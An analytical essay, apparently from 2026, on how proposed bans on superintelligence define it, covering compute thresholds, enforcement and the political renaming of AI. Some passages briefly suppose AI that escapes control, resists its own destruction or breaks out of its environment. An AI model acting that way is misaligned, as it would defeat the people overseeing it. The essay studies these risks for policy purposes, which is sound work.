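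- A very complete search engine finds every useful fact that anyone has published and returns the relevant passage. It doesn't draw conclusions or act.
- A narrow superhuman system predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist, as AlphaFold does, and does nothing else.
- A large collective consists of ten million copies of one model. Each copy is about as good as a typical professional at most cognitive tasks and works at human speed.

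| Text | Search engine | Protein system | Ten million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ban Act, early September summary | Probably not | No | Covered, even one copy |
| Ban Act, press release | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, if they count as one system |
| Ban Act's list of precursors | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | No | No | Only if they might escape control |
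| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | Possibly, if they count as one system |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | No | Only if they could destroy humanity |
| *A Narrow Path* | No | No | Probably not |

The search engine comes closest to superintelligence defined as a stock of aggregated human knowledge, but only Trump's order clearly covers it. Even that order might not cover a simple index that matches words exactly, because the full statutory text also requires a system to build models from what it perceives.

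Medicine includes diagnosis as well as recall, and this search engine cannot diagnose. That weakens a possible argument for the engine passing the cognitive test, that beating people at recall in every subject, including medicine and law, means exceeding them "across most domains". The list of precursors is more likely to apply. If the engine could find every step towards a biological weapon, it would help somebody design one, even though each step was already public.

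The protein system fails every test that requires breadth. That seems right, since hardly anyone who wants to ban superintelligence wants to ban AlphaFold, and Miotti explicitly wants to leave "benign specialised AI applications" alone. A system that was equally good at designing deadly viruses would be just as narrow but much more dangerous. It might not meet the threat tests, because a terrorist would have to do the planning, but the ban on helping to design biological weapons would cover it.

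The hardest case is the ten million agents, each of which only matches a professional. Under the early September summary, which includes the words "match or", even a single copy would be an illegal superintelligence. The press release omits those words, so if "human" means a professional, no single copy would be a superintelligence and a company could run one.

If the agents worked together, they could probably do far more than any person. DeepMind's definition might well include them, since it allows millions of copies to count as one system. A law would have to allow this explicitly. Otherwise a company could argue that it runs ten million separate systems, none of which breaks the law, or could divide the agents between subsidiaries.

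Competition and tax law already treat companies under common ownership as one in many situations, which gives legislators a model for treating copies of an AI as one system. For AI, though, a better test than ownership would probably be whether the copies share goals and information. Ten million copies that each help a different customer with homework aren't a collective in any useful sense, even if one company owns them all. Copies with different owners could also cooperate, and an ownership test would miss them.

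The group of ten million professionals would not meet the standard in *A Narrow Path*, at least by headcount, because it is a small fraction of the world's eight billion people. But if its members never slept, quit or disagreed about their goals, the group could outmatch many governments.

### Proving that a system qualifies

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". To convict, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system exceeded human performance across most domains. The defence could list domains in which it didn't, or divide the domains differently. American courts also tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so they might well take "human" to mean the best humans.

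Timing is also a problem, because nobody can test a system before it exists, and testing one that meets the threat test may already be dangerous. According to the bill's summary, the new department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but a system able to disempower humanity might not cooperate. The provision is still worth having in case the department finds a superintelligence early or the system is less capable than people feared, but it's a poor substitute for preventing one from being built.

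Supporters of a ban can reply that the sponsors' summary includes penalties for attempts, and that an attempt generally requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime rather than success. Several AI companies have publicly announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, which would make intent easier to prove than usual. Supporters can also point out that the early September definition covers systems that could "easily be modified" to meet the standard, so a developer could not escape it by leaving out a final component.

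Licensing also avoids some of these problems. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could refuse without proving that anyone had committed a crime.

These replies are good, but they rely mostly on evidence other than performance, such as a company's goals, plans and technical choices. A ban can therefore do without a perfect test of superintelligence, but it needs a description clear enough for a developer to know in advance which plans are illegal. A plan to "build the best model we can" could produce a superintelligence even if nobody intended it.

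### Compute limits as substitutes

Many proposals therefore regulate the computing power used in training. Developers know this number roughly before they start, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips and the electricity they use. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. A developer with 10,000 of them would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about a month:

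$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

| Text | Training operations | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | $10^{24}$ | Training is illegal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Reportedly $10^{25}$ | Development pauses until rules exist |
| European Union's AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk |
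| Hawley and Blumenthal | $10^{26}$ | Developers must take part in federal testing |

MIRI's draft also requires countries to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations at the same speed, so an unmonitored cluster could break the limit only very slowly. The institute's earlier draft treaty treats anyone who breaks the limit without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what the finished system could do.

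Compute is easy to measure but is only a proxy for capability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, so it would be over the reported limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, although nobody thinks it was a superintelligence. AlphaFold's 2020 version took about $3 \times 10^{21}$, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a similar model for designing viruses could be far below every limit in the table.

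Training limits also treat one copy of a model the same as ten million. If a developer trained a human-level model just below such a limit, it would not stop anyone from running many copies of the model as a collective, but a rule capping the number of chips in operation would.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls to about a third each year. A system that would take $10^{25}$ operations to train today would therefore need, after $t$ years,

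$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{3^{t}}$$

After four years that falls to about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$, 81 times less, which even MIRI's limit would allow. To address this, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill calls for rules that keep up with algorithmic efficiency, and it lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which Congress would have to approve. But regulators can only guess how much an unpublished method improves efficiency, and lowering the limit would cover more and more ordinary developers.

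Capability can also improve without further training, and such improvements would not count toward any limit on training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep more of its earlier reasoning between moves.

Defenders of compute limits usually argue that laws often rely on proxies. A limit on drivers' blood alcohol catches some people who could still drive safely and misses some who are dangerous when sober, but most countries have one because police can measure alcohol at the roadside and can't easily measure judgement. The comparison is only partly fair, because what a given amount of compute can achieve roughly triples every year, while the effect of alcohol stays the same. A compute limit therefore needs much more frequent revision.

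The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches by using compute as the starting point for a decision about capability. The act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so nobody has to decide how capable humans are. But this means the standard rises as the leading models improve, which is a drawback for anyone worried about superintelligence.

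Another possible trigger is how developers work. Casar said his bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan may add audits of it to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. An inspector could find out whether AI systems are designing their successors without testing whether any system surpasses humans. But AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, so the law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough to avoid triggering it.

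Restricting data centres is an even less precise way to target superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites warnings by Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support of another bill. Inspectors can easily find a new data centre, but the same building can run medical research or a film recommender.

### Whether humanity is too high a bar

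A ban that applied only when AI surpassed humanity as a whole might take effect too late, the opposite of the early September summary's weakness. If the number of human-level agents grew tenfold a year, it would take almost three years to go from ten million to eight billion, and the ban might allow all of that growth. By then, the people responsible for enforcing the ban could already depend on the agents or be unable to stop them.

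Supporters of a high bar can reply that a ban has to describe the outcome it is meant to prevent, but that enforcement can begin much earlier. *A Narrow Path* takes this approach. Besides prohibiting superintelligence, it would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and would require licences for large training runs. The aggregate definition then only explains the policy's purpose, and developers have to follow simpler rules.

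This reply seems convincing as long as those simpler rules exist. A statute with only the high bar would do very little, but a low bar could keep useful systems from patients, scientists and businesses long before those systems threatened anyone. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, calling for "a more measured approach".

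### What renaming AI does to the word

The administration says it adopted the new terminology because "artificial" undersells the technology. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the word makes AI "sound fake". According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's systems, while "artificial intelligence" implies only imitation or automation.

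News reports also describe an attempt to improve AI's image. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump could think the name is both more accurate and more attractive.

The word "superintelligence" already had a different meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art". Kratsios, who has to draft the federal definition, now uses it for AI in general. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him praising "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", though no nation could have adopted superintelligence in the older sense.

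The two meanings have already confused a political argument. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Trump apparently meant the AI industry, while Casar meant a hypothetical system that nobody can control. Voters who heard both could reasonably think the two men disagreed about whether to build the same thing.

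The confusion would be worse in company reports. On 28 November Trump posted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. In October he had called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that the SEC would probably need a formal rule to bind companies, and that forcing them to use the term could violate their right to free speech.

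If such a rule took effect, a supermarket that used software to predict milk sales would have to report that it used super intelligence. Investors could no longer tell from the word whether a company was forecasting sales or trying to build AI that surpassed humanity. Prosecutors could no longer use a company's announcement that it was building superintelligence to help prove an attempt to break a ban, because every AI company would have to describe its work that way.

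The order has had little legal effect so far. It doesn't alter existing statutes, and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* treats it mainly as a terminology problem for organizations that manage AI risks, which may need one word for federal agencies and another for state laws and international standards. Congress can also define terms as it likes in a new statute, so the Sanders and Casar bill would not cover spam filters just because federal agencies call them super intelligence.

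The greater risk would come from the definition Kratsios has to propose. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, anyone proposing a ban would have to explain each time that they meant something different by the term than other statutes do. They could do so, but the bill would be harder to defend in a short interview.

Sanders and Casar can change their wording if they reintroduce their bill, which expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so a new version would at least get a friendlier hearing. It could keep the threat test and the list of precursors without using the word "superintelligence", but the cognitive test would still need a comparison group and a margin.
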